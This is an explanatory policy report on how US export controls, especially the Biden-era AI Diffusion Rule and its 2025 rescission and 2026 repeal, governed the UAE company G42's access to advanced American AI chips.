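# G42 under the Biden AI Diffusion Rule and its rescission

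## G42 and its access to American chips before 2025

G42, formally Group 42 Holding, is an artificial intelligence company based in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates. It builds data centres, sells cloud computing and develops AI models. Much of this work needs advanced chips from American companies, which G42 can import into the UAE only with the US government's permission. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule), which capped the computing power that the UAE could import. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. It then negotiated chip access directly with the UAE.

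G42 was founded in 2018 and has very close ties to the Emirati state. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*, also identifies him as the controlling shareholder. Other investors include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and the American private equity firm Silver Lake. The chief executive, Peng Xiao, gave up US citizenship for Emirati citizenship.

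G42 is a holding company whose two most important businesses for chips are Core42, which runs cloud and AI infrastructure, and Khazna, which builds data centres and leases them out. At the start of 2025, G42 owned 60% of Khazna, and the state-owned telecoms company e& owned the rest. These ownership figures come from *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, an early-2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper is the fullest account of G42's position at that time. Its four authors toured a G42 site in late 2024 and interviewed officials and executives. The UAE government paid some of the delegation's travel costs.

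### How the licence requirement reached the UAE

An export licence is permission for a particular export, granted by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Whether a seller needs one depends first on the item and the destination. The seller looks up the item on BIS's control list, which has a separate entry for the most advanced AI chips, and the destination in the Country Groups, which the regulations use to classify countries. If that combination requires a licence and no exception applies, the seller files an application that names the goods and the recipient. BIS can refuse the application, approve it, or approve it with conditions that bind the parties after the chips have arrived.

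BIS introduced its controls on advanced chips in October 2022, but they targeted China and did not restrict sales by Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to buyers in Abu Dhabi before 2023. The first sign of a change came in August 2023, when Nvidia disclosed that it now needed licences to sell some of its A100 and H100 data-centre chips to certain customers, including in parts of the Middle East. According to Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips*, Nvidia's filing did not name the countries.

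A general rule followed in October, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to every country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. The UAE was in D:4 and in neither favoured group, so from 17 November 2023 exporting these chips there required a licence or a licence exception.

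The revisions were still aimed at China. BIS wrote that they would further restrict China's ability to obtain technology for its military, and the law firm Hogan Lovells linked the longer list of countries to the risk of diversion, in which a chip sold to a permitted buyer ends up with a forbidden one. In keeping with that aim, BIS adopted a presumption of approval for destinations outside Macau and group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in one of those places. G42 has its headquarters in Abu Dhabi, so under the rule an application to supply it carried a presumption of approval. The slow approvals of 2024 are therefore hard to explain from the text of the rule alone, and stem mostly from G42's own history.

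G42 could also use American chips without importing them, because a chip that stays in the United States needs no export licence. Albergotti (2024) reported that G42 had been training its advanced models since 2023 in data centres in California and Texas, through a partnership with the American chipmaker Cerebras. This gave G42 computing power but did not help it build data centres in the UAE. Cerebras also obtained a BIS licence to sell its CS-2 systems in the UAE, according to Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO*.

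### The China question

G42 had bought servers and other data-centre equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company under US sanctions. It had worked with the Chinese genomics company BGI during the Covid-19 pandemic, and it held about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that US officials had been pressing the Emiratis over these ties for months. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the CIA director, William Burns, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, were among the officials who led the talks, and the possibility of sanctions came up.

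In January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), wrote to Raimondo asking whether G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates belonged on the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations that face its strictest export restrictions. He argued that hardware and software from G42's American suppliers might pass to its Chinese affiliates, and that Huawei could gain access to advanced computing through cloud services from partners like G42. The second risk is harder to address because a customer in China could rent time on a chip that never leaves Abu Dhabi, which involves no smuggling and would not be detected by physical security at the data centre.

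Gallagher's evidence consisted of affiliations: Xiao's earlier post at a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati maker of surveillance tools; that subsidiary's offshoot in Beijing; and research links between Emirati and Chinese institutions. He cited no case of a controlled chip reaching China through G42. His case seems to me fairly representative of the public evidence, which gives plenty of reason to ask questions but documents no diversion. An Entity List designation would also have targeted a company headed by the UAE president's brother, and Dent and Rumley (2024), in *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*, thought it might have affected the stability of the whole US-UAE relationship.

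In response, Xiao announced in December 2023 that G42 would phase out Huawei hardware. "We cannot work with both sides," he told the Financial Times (Confino, *'We cannot work with both sides'*, 2023). After Gallagher's letter, G42 denied any connection to the Chinese government or its military industry (Export Compliance Daily, *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure*, 2024). In February 2024 its investment arm said that it had sold all its Chinese holdings.

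The evidence that G42 removed its Chinese hardware is stronger than the evidence that it gave up its Chinese investments. A G42 representative told CSIS that the company had scrapped Chinese equipment worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though another conceded that much of it was already well depreciated. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched Huawei equipment being removed. Microsoft had an interest in the outcome, but this is at least eyewitness testimony. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that G42's Chinese investments had moved to Lunate, a newer Abu Dhabi investment firm that also answers to Sheikh Tahnoon. CSIS judged this closer to a reorganisation than a true divestment, and noted that e&, then still Khazna's co-owner, continued to work with Huawei.

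G42 also tightened security at its data centres. It barred Chinese nationals from working in them, separated the computing hardware from systems such as cameras and cooling, monitored workloads for signs of very large training runs, and hired US defence contractors to test its defences by attacking them. CSIS researchers found the controls at the site they visited consistent with normal American commercial practice. But they questioned whether commercial practice is enough anywhere, since companies usually design it to stop criminals, not a determined state. A G42 executive complained to them that compliance costs were driving customers to less careful competitors. Emirati officials complained that D:4 put them in a group with Pakistan and Yemen, and that nobody in the US government would tell them what it would take to leave.

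### The arrangement with Microsoft

In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 for a minority stake (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser who had earlier raised concerns about G42 in Abu Dhabi, called the deal a "positive development" because it offered an alternative to Huawei.

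Alongside the investment the two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The name misleads a little. The parties are G42 and Microsoft, and the two governments took part as close consultants to the drafting. In Microsoft's later description, both companies must meet or exceed US standards in these areas:

- cybersecurity and the physical security of sites
- export controls and the transfer of technology
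- data protection and responsible AI
- "know your customer" checks, which establish who is really using the computing power

According to CSIS, which cites the news outlet Semafor, Microsoft's deal with G42 forbids G42 to use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and G42 needs Microsoft's consent before it shares the technology with other governments or militaries. In practice, this made G42's access to the chips depend on an American company with its own licences at stake.

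The agreement did not itself deliver any chips. Smith told Reuters (2024) in May that a second phase, which had no firm timeline, might include exporting model weights, the learned numbers that make a trained AI system work. In July the Select Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee jointly asked the White House for an intelligence review of G42's Chinese ties. When Select Committee members then travelled to the region, their meetings in the UAE were cancelled at the last moment at the request of the Emirati ambassador in Washington.

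### The chips that arrived

In December 2024 Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* reported that the US government had licensed exports of advanced AI chips to a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE. One source said the approval came in September. The licence required Microsoft to keep out personnel from D:5 countries and anyone on the Entity List, and this restriction covered staff of any organisation headquartered in China. The licence also barred anyone from using the chips to train models for people from D:5 countries, including remote customers.

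The chips that can be counted belonged to Microsoft. In a November 2025 account of its spending in the UAE, Microsoft wrote that it was one of few companies to obtain export licences under Biden, and that these had let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips in the country, in a mix of A100s, H100s and newer H200s. Microsoft ran the chips in its own cloud. G42 and Khazna supplied buildings, and G42 could use the computing power as a partner and customer.

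What G42 received in its own name is less clear. Albergotti reported in September 2024 that the US had approved a sale of Nvidia chips to G42 itself, including a sizable order of H100s. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) repeated that G42 secured licences to buy chips under Biden. Neither report gave a quantity. They may describe the approval that Axios reported, or a separate and probably small one.

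Either way, the amounts were modest. Microsoft did not explain its conversion, but an A100 peaks at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and an H100 at about 989 trillion, which would make 21,500 A100s equivalent to roughly 6,800 H100s. G42 and Khazna were then building three data centres for Microsoft, two of 30 megawatts and one of 100. A 30-megawatt site holds about 15,000 H100s, according to a CSIS estimate, so all the chips Microsoft had accumulated under Biden would have filled less than half of one.

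### What G42 wanted to build

Khazna already had about 360 megawatts of data centres in the UAE, and its chief executive publicly expected at least 850 megawatts by 2029. G42 executives privately told CSIS about much larger plans. They aimed to open roughly 100 megawatts by the end of 2025, including the two smaller Microsoft sites, and hundreds of megawatts by the end of 2026, including the 100-megawatt centre in Ajman, one of the northern emirates. They wanted multiple gigawatts by the end of 2027, some of it abroad.

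G42's main foreign project was a data centre in Kenya, which it announced in March 2024 with a local firm, EcoCloud. The companies planned to run it on geothermal power and expand it from 100 megawatts to one gigawatt. Microsoft joined two months later, and the partners committed an initial $1 billion to a wider package of Kenyan digital investments.

G42 executives thought they could eventually reach about 5 gigawatts in the UAE, mostly for running AI models rather than training them. They gave no date, and hinted that they would look for other partners if Microsoft could not fill the data centres fast enough. They voiced these ambitions in private meetings, so the figures deserve some caution. At CSIS's estimate of about 300,000 H100s per 500 megawatts, 5 gigawatts would take around three million. Microsoft's Biden-era chip total was less than 0.25 per cent of that.

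## How the AI Diffusion Rule capped chips for the UAE and G42

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. BIS wrote in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that advanced AI models could help people make weapons of mass destruction, mount cyber attacks and run mass surveillance. It also saw large economic benefits in AI, and wanted trusted buyers abroad to have chips as long as China did not get them. Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. They could also rent computing power in data centres outside China, a gap that had concerned BIS for several years, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's guide to the rule, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025).

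### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but eased that requirement for some countries. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, France, Japan and Taiwan, kept almost unrestricted access. Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained almost completely cut off. Every other country was in the middle tier (Tier 2), where buyers could import chips up to a cap.

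The UAE was in the middle tier because it was on neither list. BIS favoured the 18 countries because their governments had "implemented measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies" and because it expected their companies to use AI in ways that served American interests. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) points out that the UAE was a major investor in AI but stood outside the West's intelligence-sharing arrangements. The middle tier also contained Switzerland, Poland, Israel and India, so it singled out the UAE less than D:4, the grouping that had annoyed Emirati officials.

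Chip exports to Emirati buyers already required a licence, but the rule capped approvals. BIS would presume approval until the UAE had used up its country allocation, and would refuse applications after that.

### How the rule measured chips

The rule set its caps in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in each value). This puts operations of different bit lengths on one scale. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about twice as many 8-bit operations, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 in both cases.

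Each middle-tier country received an allocation of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the whole of the UAE could receive 50,000 of them. The cap was cumulative, so the country could have used all of it in 2025 and then waited until 2028. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that less powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count toward the cap.

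Newer chips have a higher TPP, so the same allocation covers fewer of them. Harithas puts it at about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 GB300s. The total computing power allowed would have stayed the same, although Harithas describes the cap as shrinking. The UAE's position would have weakened relative to countries without a cap, as the largest data centres elsewhere kept growing.

According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, exports counted against the allocation from 1 January 2025, although companies did not have to comply until 15 May. A large shipment to Abu Dhabi in March would therefore have reduced what was left for everyone else in the country.

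### The routes open to G42

G42 could have received chips by five routes. The limits below come from the rule's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), and the H100 figures use the conversion above.

| Route | Limit | H100 equivalents | Used up the UAE's allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year | About 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP for the whole country, 2025 to 2027 | About 50,000 | Yes |
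| Ordinary licences after a government agreement | Up to 1.58 billion TPP for the whole country | Up to about 100,000 | Yes |
| National VEU status | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027, per company in each country | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
| Renting from a company with universal VEU status | 7% of that company's total AI computing power | Depends on the company | No |

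**Small orders** needed no licence. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the exception as covering orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips, but the rule's text makes this a yearly total for the ultimate parent company, so Core42 and Khazna could not each have claimed a separate allowance. Still, one year's allowance was a quarter of everything Microsoft had accumulated in the UAE under Biden. A separate clause listed the exceptions that exporters could use for advanced chips bound for D:4 countries and omitted this one, apparently through a drafting slip. BIS probably did not intend to exclude the UAE, because the exception's own terms rule out only Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), another law firm's guide, treats the exception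 as open to the whole middle tier.

For anything larger, the seller had to apply for an ordinary licence with a purchase order. BIS would generally license only the quantity on that order, and the licence would last one year instead of the usual four, which made it hard to reserve part of the allocation in advance. G42 would also have shared the 50,000 with every other buyer in the country, including American companies without VEU status, whose licensed chips counted against the country that hosted them. Covington's table suggests that BIS would have kept approving those companies' applications even after the cap had closed to Emirati companies.

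Microsoft's existing chips were equivalent to 21,500 A100s. At a TPP of 4,992 (312 × 16) per A100, they totalled about 107 million TPP. That would have used 13.6% of the UAE's allocation, but chips that arrived before 2025 did not count. The rule's text is unclear about any chips that BIS licensed in 2024 but that arrived later. The allocation was a bigger obstacle to Microsoft's planned expansion. CSIS estimated that the three data centres G42 and Khazna were building for Microsoft could hold nearly 100,000 H100s, about twice the national allocation.

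The UAE could have raised its allocation by up to 100% through a government-to-government agreement if Washington accepted its assurances about protecting the chips. The increase was at the US government's discretion, and BIS listed no countries as having earned one when it published the rule. The UAE had already taken a step toward an agreement by signing a memorandum on AI cooperation with the United States in September 2024. But even a doubled allocation would barely have covered Microsoft's three sites.

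### National VEU status

National VEU status would have allowed G42 the most chips of its own. BIS would have approved the company once and then let it import chips without separate licences, up to a limit on the total it had installed in each country. The limit started at 40,000 H100 equivalents in the first quarter of 2025 and rose by 20,000 a quarter, reaching 100,000 by the end of the year and 120,000 in early 2026. It then rose by 50,000 a quarter to 270,000 at the end of 2026, and was 320,000 for the whole of 2027. Each step in the rule is an exact multiple of 15,825 TPP, so BIS seems to have drawn up the schedule in H100s. Gibson Dunn reports that BIS set these limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

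In return G42 would have taken on a long list of duties, including:

- data-centre security consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security programme for cloud services, by 15 January 2026
- no reliance on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in China or another embargoed country
- no unescorted access for anyone who had worked for the government or military of such a country, or for a company on the Entity List, such as Huawei
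- reports to BIS twice a year on its chips and customers, and a way of verifying that the chips had stayed in the country, such as timing signals to nearby secure servers

G42 had already done some of this. It told CSIS that it had voluntarily adopted over 100 controls from the US government catalogue that FedRAMP draws on, and it had removed its Huawei hardware. Other conditions would have been harder to meet. G42 and all its parents and subsidiaries would have had to follow US limits on investing in Chinese technology as if they were American companies. It is unclear whether this requirement would have covered Lunate, the Abu Dhabi firm that took over G42's Chinese holdings. The rule also barred ties to "military end users" without naming a country. Because G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, BIS would have had to decide whether the UAE's security services counted. BIS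 also had to consider counterintelligence concerns about an applicant's managers and owners, and Gallagher had attacked G42 on that subject a year earlier.

G42's access also depended partly on the U.S. and UAE governments. Under one passage of the rule, BIS "may" seek assurances from the host government before it grants national VEU status, but a later guideline is stricter and makes companies from the middle tier eligible only if their government has an arrangement with the United States. If either government withdrew from the arrangement, BIS could revoke the company's status, so G42 could have lost its access in a diplomatic dispute even if it met every technical standard.

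### Renting from an American company

Universal VEU status was open only to companies from the United States and the 18 allies. These companies could build data centres in the UAE without a licence for each shipment, but the rule limited where they could put their computing power. An American company had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, and could place no more than 25% outside the favoured countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. Under these limits, Microsoft would have needed the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s worldwide to fill all three of its planned UAE sites.

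The rule put no limit on how many companies could do this. Amazon, Google and Oracle could each have brought 7% of their computing power to the UAE without any of it counting against the national allocation. The country's total computing power therefore had no fixed ceiling, but the rule limited how much of it an Emirati company could own.

For G42 this would have continued its existing arrangement with Microsoft. BIS also planned to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days, but set no such deadline for national status. Harithas expected this difference to push middle-tier data-centre owners, who have loans to repay, into leasing their space to American companies.

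Renting came with a restriction on training. Without BIS's permission, a company with VEU status could not train a closed AI model for G42 if the training took 10²⁶ or more operations, and G42 could not train one itself in the UAE under national status. BIS also warned cloud providers in the United States, where G42 already rented computing power, that if they trained such a model for a company from outside the favoured countries, they risked helping it to export the model's weights illegally. But no existing model met the threshold in January 2025, and the rule did not restrict running finished models, which was most of what G42 planned to do in the UAE. Microsoft could also have kept the weights of its most advanced models at a secure site it operated in the UAE, but giving them to G42 would have required a licence, with a presumption that BIS would refuse it.

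### Sites outside the UAE

G42 could not have avoided the rule by building in an allied country. The exception for the 18 allies applied only to companies both headquartered and located in those countries, so an Emirati-owned data centre in France would still have needed a licence or a separate national VEU authorisation for France.

It is less certain how BIS would have treated the licence application. Covington reads the rule as presuming approval for any site in a favoured country, unless the owner came from an embargoed one. The text mostly supports this, although another clause extends the allocation policy to companies with headquarters in the middle tier, wherever they build. Covington's reading seems the better one, because BIS counted chips by destination and France had no allocation to use up. It would have left a lot of room to build in France. Semafor's *UAE bets big on French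 AI with billions of investments* (2025) reported in February that the UAE planned a one-gigawatt data centre there. By CSIS's estimate of chips per megawatt, that would take about 600,000 H100s, nearly twice what national VEU status allowed one company in one country.

Kenya, where G42 planned another large data centre, was in the middle tier with its own allocation of 50,000 chips. The data centre's first 100 megawatts could have used the whole allocation. To install more chips, G42 would have needed a national VEU authorisation for Kenya or a tenant with universal VEU status.

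### Whether the rule shut G42 out

By these figures, the cap would not have conflicted with G42's plans until 2027. With national VEU status, G42 could have owned 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025, nearly 15 times what Microsoft had accumulated in the UAE under Biden, in addition to whatever it rented. At CSIS's rate of power per chip, the 270,000 allowed at the end of 2026 would fill about 450 megawatts, in line with G42's aim of opening hundreds of megawatts by then. In 2027, G42 wanted multiple gigawatts, but its cap would have allowed only a little over 500 megawatts in the UAE. Its executives eventually hoped for 5 gigawatts, more than nine times the cap. Only American companies could have supplied most of the difference.

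All of this depends on G42 obtaining the status. Without it, the company would have had only the small-order exception and a share of 50,000 chips, which is close to nothing for a company with its plans. Harithas thought the UAE was well placed to qualify because it had already negotiated the Microsoft deal and the memorandum with Washington. That seems plausible, but BIS would have had wide discretion, and doubts about G42's Chinese ties remained.

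Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank in Washington, said in *Tighter US chip rules offer challenges and opportunities* (Pasquali, 2025) that the rules "take the Microsoft-G42 deal and turn it into a general framework". His analysis for Carnegie, *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), traces the rule partly to the G42 negotiations, which had taken months and frustrated most of those involved. US officials wanted a standard procedure to replace such deals. He names G42 as a company that could seek national VEU status.

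Good evidence supports this reading. The security duties, the break with Chinese suppliers, the checks on customers and the ban on using the chips for surveillance all have counterparts in G42's agreement with Microsoft. The rule also addressed some of G42's complaints. One of its executives had told CSIS that Washington should standardise its compliance requirements and apply them to companies worldwide. Emirati officials had called an earlier version of the VEU programme promising.

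The comparison fits universal VEU status best, since that kept an American company in charge of the chips. National status would have given G42 similar obligations but no American partner to supervise it, and so more independence than the Microsoft deal allowed. The rule also set a fixed limit on quantity, which Winter-Levy's description leaves out. G42 might have accepted some kind of limit. The same executive told CSIS that the United States could reasonably keep its newest chips to itself for about six months before exporting them. But such a delay would still have let G42 buy as many chips as it could afford, while the rule's caps would eventually have stopped it from buying more.

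The caps of 50,000 and 320,000 never became binding and never limited a shipment, though for four months the rule could affect G42's planning and bargaining position. In late January 2025, Freshfields' *AI Models, Chips, and Data Centers Targeted* (2025) said it was still unclear how BIS would implement the caps. When the Trump administration announced the rescission in May, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

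## What the May 2025 rescission changed and what it left in force

Nvidia criticized the AI Diffusion Rule as soon as the Biden administration announced it on 13 January 2025. Ned Finkle, the company's vice president of government affairs, called it a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". Combs's *US commerce official defends Biden’s AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms* also quotes a source at Nvidia who said that countries such as the UAE would find it harder to build computing capacity even for ordinary uses such as health care and scientific research.

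That probably overstates the effect on hospitals and laboratories. The licence-free allowance of about 1,700 H100s a year was more than research and small commercial projects typically need, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The caps mattered to companies that wanted very large data centres, such as G42.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and a G42 board member, made a narrower case on 27 February in Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. He named the UAE among nine "American friends" that the rule had put in the middle tier. He wanted the new administration to remove the caps but keep the security standards for data centres and the restrictions on how customers use AI. He argued mainly that customers choosing a cloud provider want to be confident they can buy more computing power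 in later years, and that a cap weakens this confidence long before anyone reaches it. Smith expected such customers to turn to Chinese suppliers, which would make the rule "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector".

Both parts of the request suited Microsoft. The rule's 7% limit was an obstacle to Microsoft's planned UAE sites, and its agreement with G42 already committed both companies to similar security standards. Smith gave no example of a customer that had switched to a Chinese supplier, but the concern was plausible in the UAE, where G42 had used Huawei equipment until recently.

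### The case for the rule

Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden as under secretary of commerce, defended the rule at a CSIS event the day after the announcement. He said US chip controls were meant to stop China from building language models that could threaten the United States and its allies. When asked whether the controls were pushing China to replace American technology, he replied that China had been trying to do that anyway, and that he would rather it spent money on a chip industry than on missiles. This is a reasonable answer about China's own industry, but it doesn't address Smith's argument, which was about buyers in third countries.

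Carnegie's analysis, published on 8 May, defends the rule more fully as a compromise between controlling the technology, promoting American exports and gaining leverage over other governments. The largest computing clusters would stay in the United States and a few close allies, while most ordinary sales would go ahead. Countries in between would get more chips if they adopted American security standards.

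Carnegie thought the details needed work. It would have dropped the 7% limit, because the security requirements and the 25% limit on the whole middle tier already achieved most of its purpose. It would also have cut the licence-free allowance to about 300 H100s, since a buyer could set up several shell companies and claim the allowance for each. It also wanted governments to know that a good enough offer could move them into the favoured group. Emirati officials had made much the same complaint about D:4. But Carnegie named Israel, Switzerland and the whole EU as deserving immediate promotion, and not the UAE.

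Carnegie expected the administration to repeal the rule and fall back on the older controls, and called this a reasonable short-term response. But it thought repeal would make smuggling harder to fight. After the Biden administration put controls on the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia, and controls there would probably move it somewhere else again. A worldwide licence requirement is a way to avoid this.

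Carnegie also worried that repeal would waste American leverage, especially if Washington made "overly generous deals with a few partners in the Gulf". Data centres would then move to countries with large subsidies and different interests. It wanted Washington to require Gulf states to stop investing in China's AI and chip industries in return for American chips.

It also doubted that the government had enough staff to negotiate with every country separately. Four departments can review a licence application and vote to refuse it or add conditions. The Microsoft-G42 deal alone had taken months, and the Biden administration never reached a broader agreement with the UAE. This seems a strong argument against dozens of separate deals, but a weaker one against a deal with the UAE, which was rich, keen to buy and already in talks. A shortage of staff was a bigger risk for countries further down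 the queue.

### Two versions of the announcement

BIS announced the rescission in a press release that has two versions. The PDF, dated 12 May 2025, states that the Commerce Department had "initiated" a rescission. The web page, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), is dated 13 May and uses "announced" instead. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) used "initiated" on 13 May, then added a note on 16 May that BIS had published an updated release, so BIS may have changed the word within days.

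The May 2025 announcement did not repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, because BIS has to publish a new regulation to remove an existing one. BIS promised to do so later but gave no date. The Commerce Department eventually explained that it had only begun the process, and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it had finished.

The immediate change was that Jeffery Kessler, the new under secretary, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. He also called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". BIS complained that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. This was true of Poland, but hardly of the UAE, because buyers there had needed licences since 2023. In another statement, quoted in the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS promised "a much simpler rule" as a replacement.

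### What G42 still needed

The law firm Baker McKenzie concluded that, for compliance purposes, the announcement appeared to return the regulations to where they stood before January 2025. The UAE was still in D:4, so the October 2023 licence requirement still applied to it. The end of the caps allowed BIS to license more than 50,000 H100s for the country, but BIS could also refuse to license any, so G42 was not entitled to chips.

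With the rescission, G42 also lost the prospect of national VEU status and, on Baker McKenzie's reading, the rule's new licence exceptions, including the one for small orders. It was left with ordinary licence applications, and the number of chips it got would depend mostly on relations between the US and UAE governments, which concluded an AI agreement that same month.

BIS issued three guidance documents alongside the announcement:

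- **Chinese chips.** BIS warned that anyone who used advanced chips designed in China, anywhere in the world, might be breaking US export law, because the makers had probably used American technology without permission. It named three Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.
- **Training for Chinese customers.** A company might need a licence to supply chips to a cloud provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train models for Chinese companies, and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS could also put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they had broken no rule.
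- **Diversion.** BIS listed warning signs, such as a buyer that would not reveal where it planned to install the chips, and advised sellers to check customers' ownership and data centres.

BIS had removed the caps that Smith thought would drive buyers to China, and at the same time its warning about Huawei made it legally riskier for them to go there. G42 had already scrapped its Huawei equipment, so it had little to change. The other two documents partly overlapped with the conditions for national VEU status but were much weaker, since BIS only encouraged sellers to consider the new checks.

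### Eighteen months on the books

BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's published agenda said that draft would rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule and create a more streamlined framework. In mid-2026 BIS still planned to finish by the end of the fiscal year in September, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Export rules are exempt from public consultation, so that requirement does not explain the delay.

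Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the press release was a rule. If it was, the Commerce Department had to send it to Congress before it could take effect, and Congress could then vote to block it. The department argued that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion over enforcement.

GAO disagreed in part. In its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026), it found that the planned repeal was not yet final, so there was nothing to send to Congress. But the refusal to enforce was final, applied to everyone and changed what companies had to do, so GAO concluded that the Commerce Department should have submitted it. It noted that the department had promised a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to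 reconcile with a purely internal instruction.

The decision had little practical effect because GAO cannot force BIS to enforce a rule, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted. But it left exporters with some risk. The law firm Pillsbury warned that the government has five years to pursue export violations, so a company that had relied on the press release could not be entirely sure it was safe from enforcement.

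This risk was probably smaller for sales to G42 than for sales to buyers in India or Poland. A seller shipping to Abu Dhabi needed a licence with or without the AI Diffusion Rule, and a licence covered the sale in either case, whereas a seller shipping to India without a licence was relying on the press release alone. The country allocation did not change this, because it governed which licences BIS granted and placed no separate duty on the seller.

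### Which parts BIS enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule also caused confusion because it had overwritten older text. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country had needed a licence for advanced chips, even when buying for sites elsewhere. For the most powerful chips, the rule moved that requirement into its new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the new requirement, some exporters wondered whether the old one still applied.

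In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026, BIS said that the older licence requirement still applied and that it was not enforcing only the requirements the AI Diffusion Rule had added. It told legitimate data-centre operators that they could keep using chips they already had.

BIS described the whole arrangement in July 2026, in the rule that moved the UAE out of D:4, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The regulations still required a licence for advanced chips everywhere in the world. Citing the May 2025 announcement and the May 2026 guidance, BIS explained that it enforced this only for two sets of buyers:

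- those in countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6
- those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in D:5 or Macau, wherever they were

For more than a year, BIS required a licence for G42's most advanced chips under a clause introduced by the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had rejected the rule but was still using part of it to control sales to the UAE.

Moving the UAE to A:5 would have freed it from the requirement under this policy. BIS therefore made an exception and kept enforcing the requirement there for everyone but the Emirati government and approved companies.

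### The formal repeal

BIS finally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS stated there that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed most of the old rule, including the controls on model weights and several licence exceptions. BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

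Whether this is the replacement that BIS promised depends partly on what counts as a replacement. Its summary describes no national caps and no division of countries into three groups. The measure does add licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers unusually likely to be used for diversion. American companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. This looks a lot like the pattern Carnegie predicted in May 2025, when it expected new controls on Southeast Asia and thought smugglers might then try Latin America.

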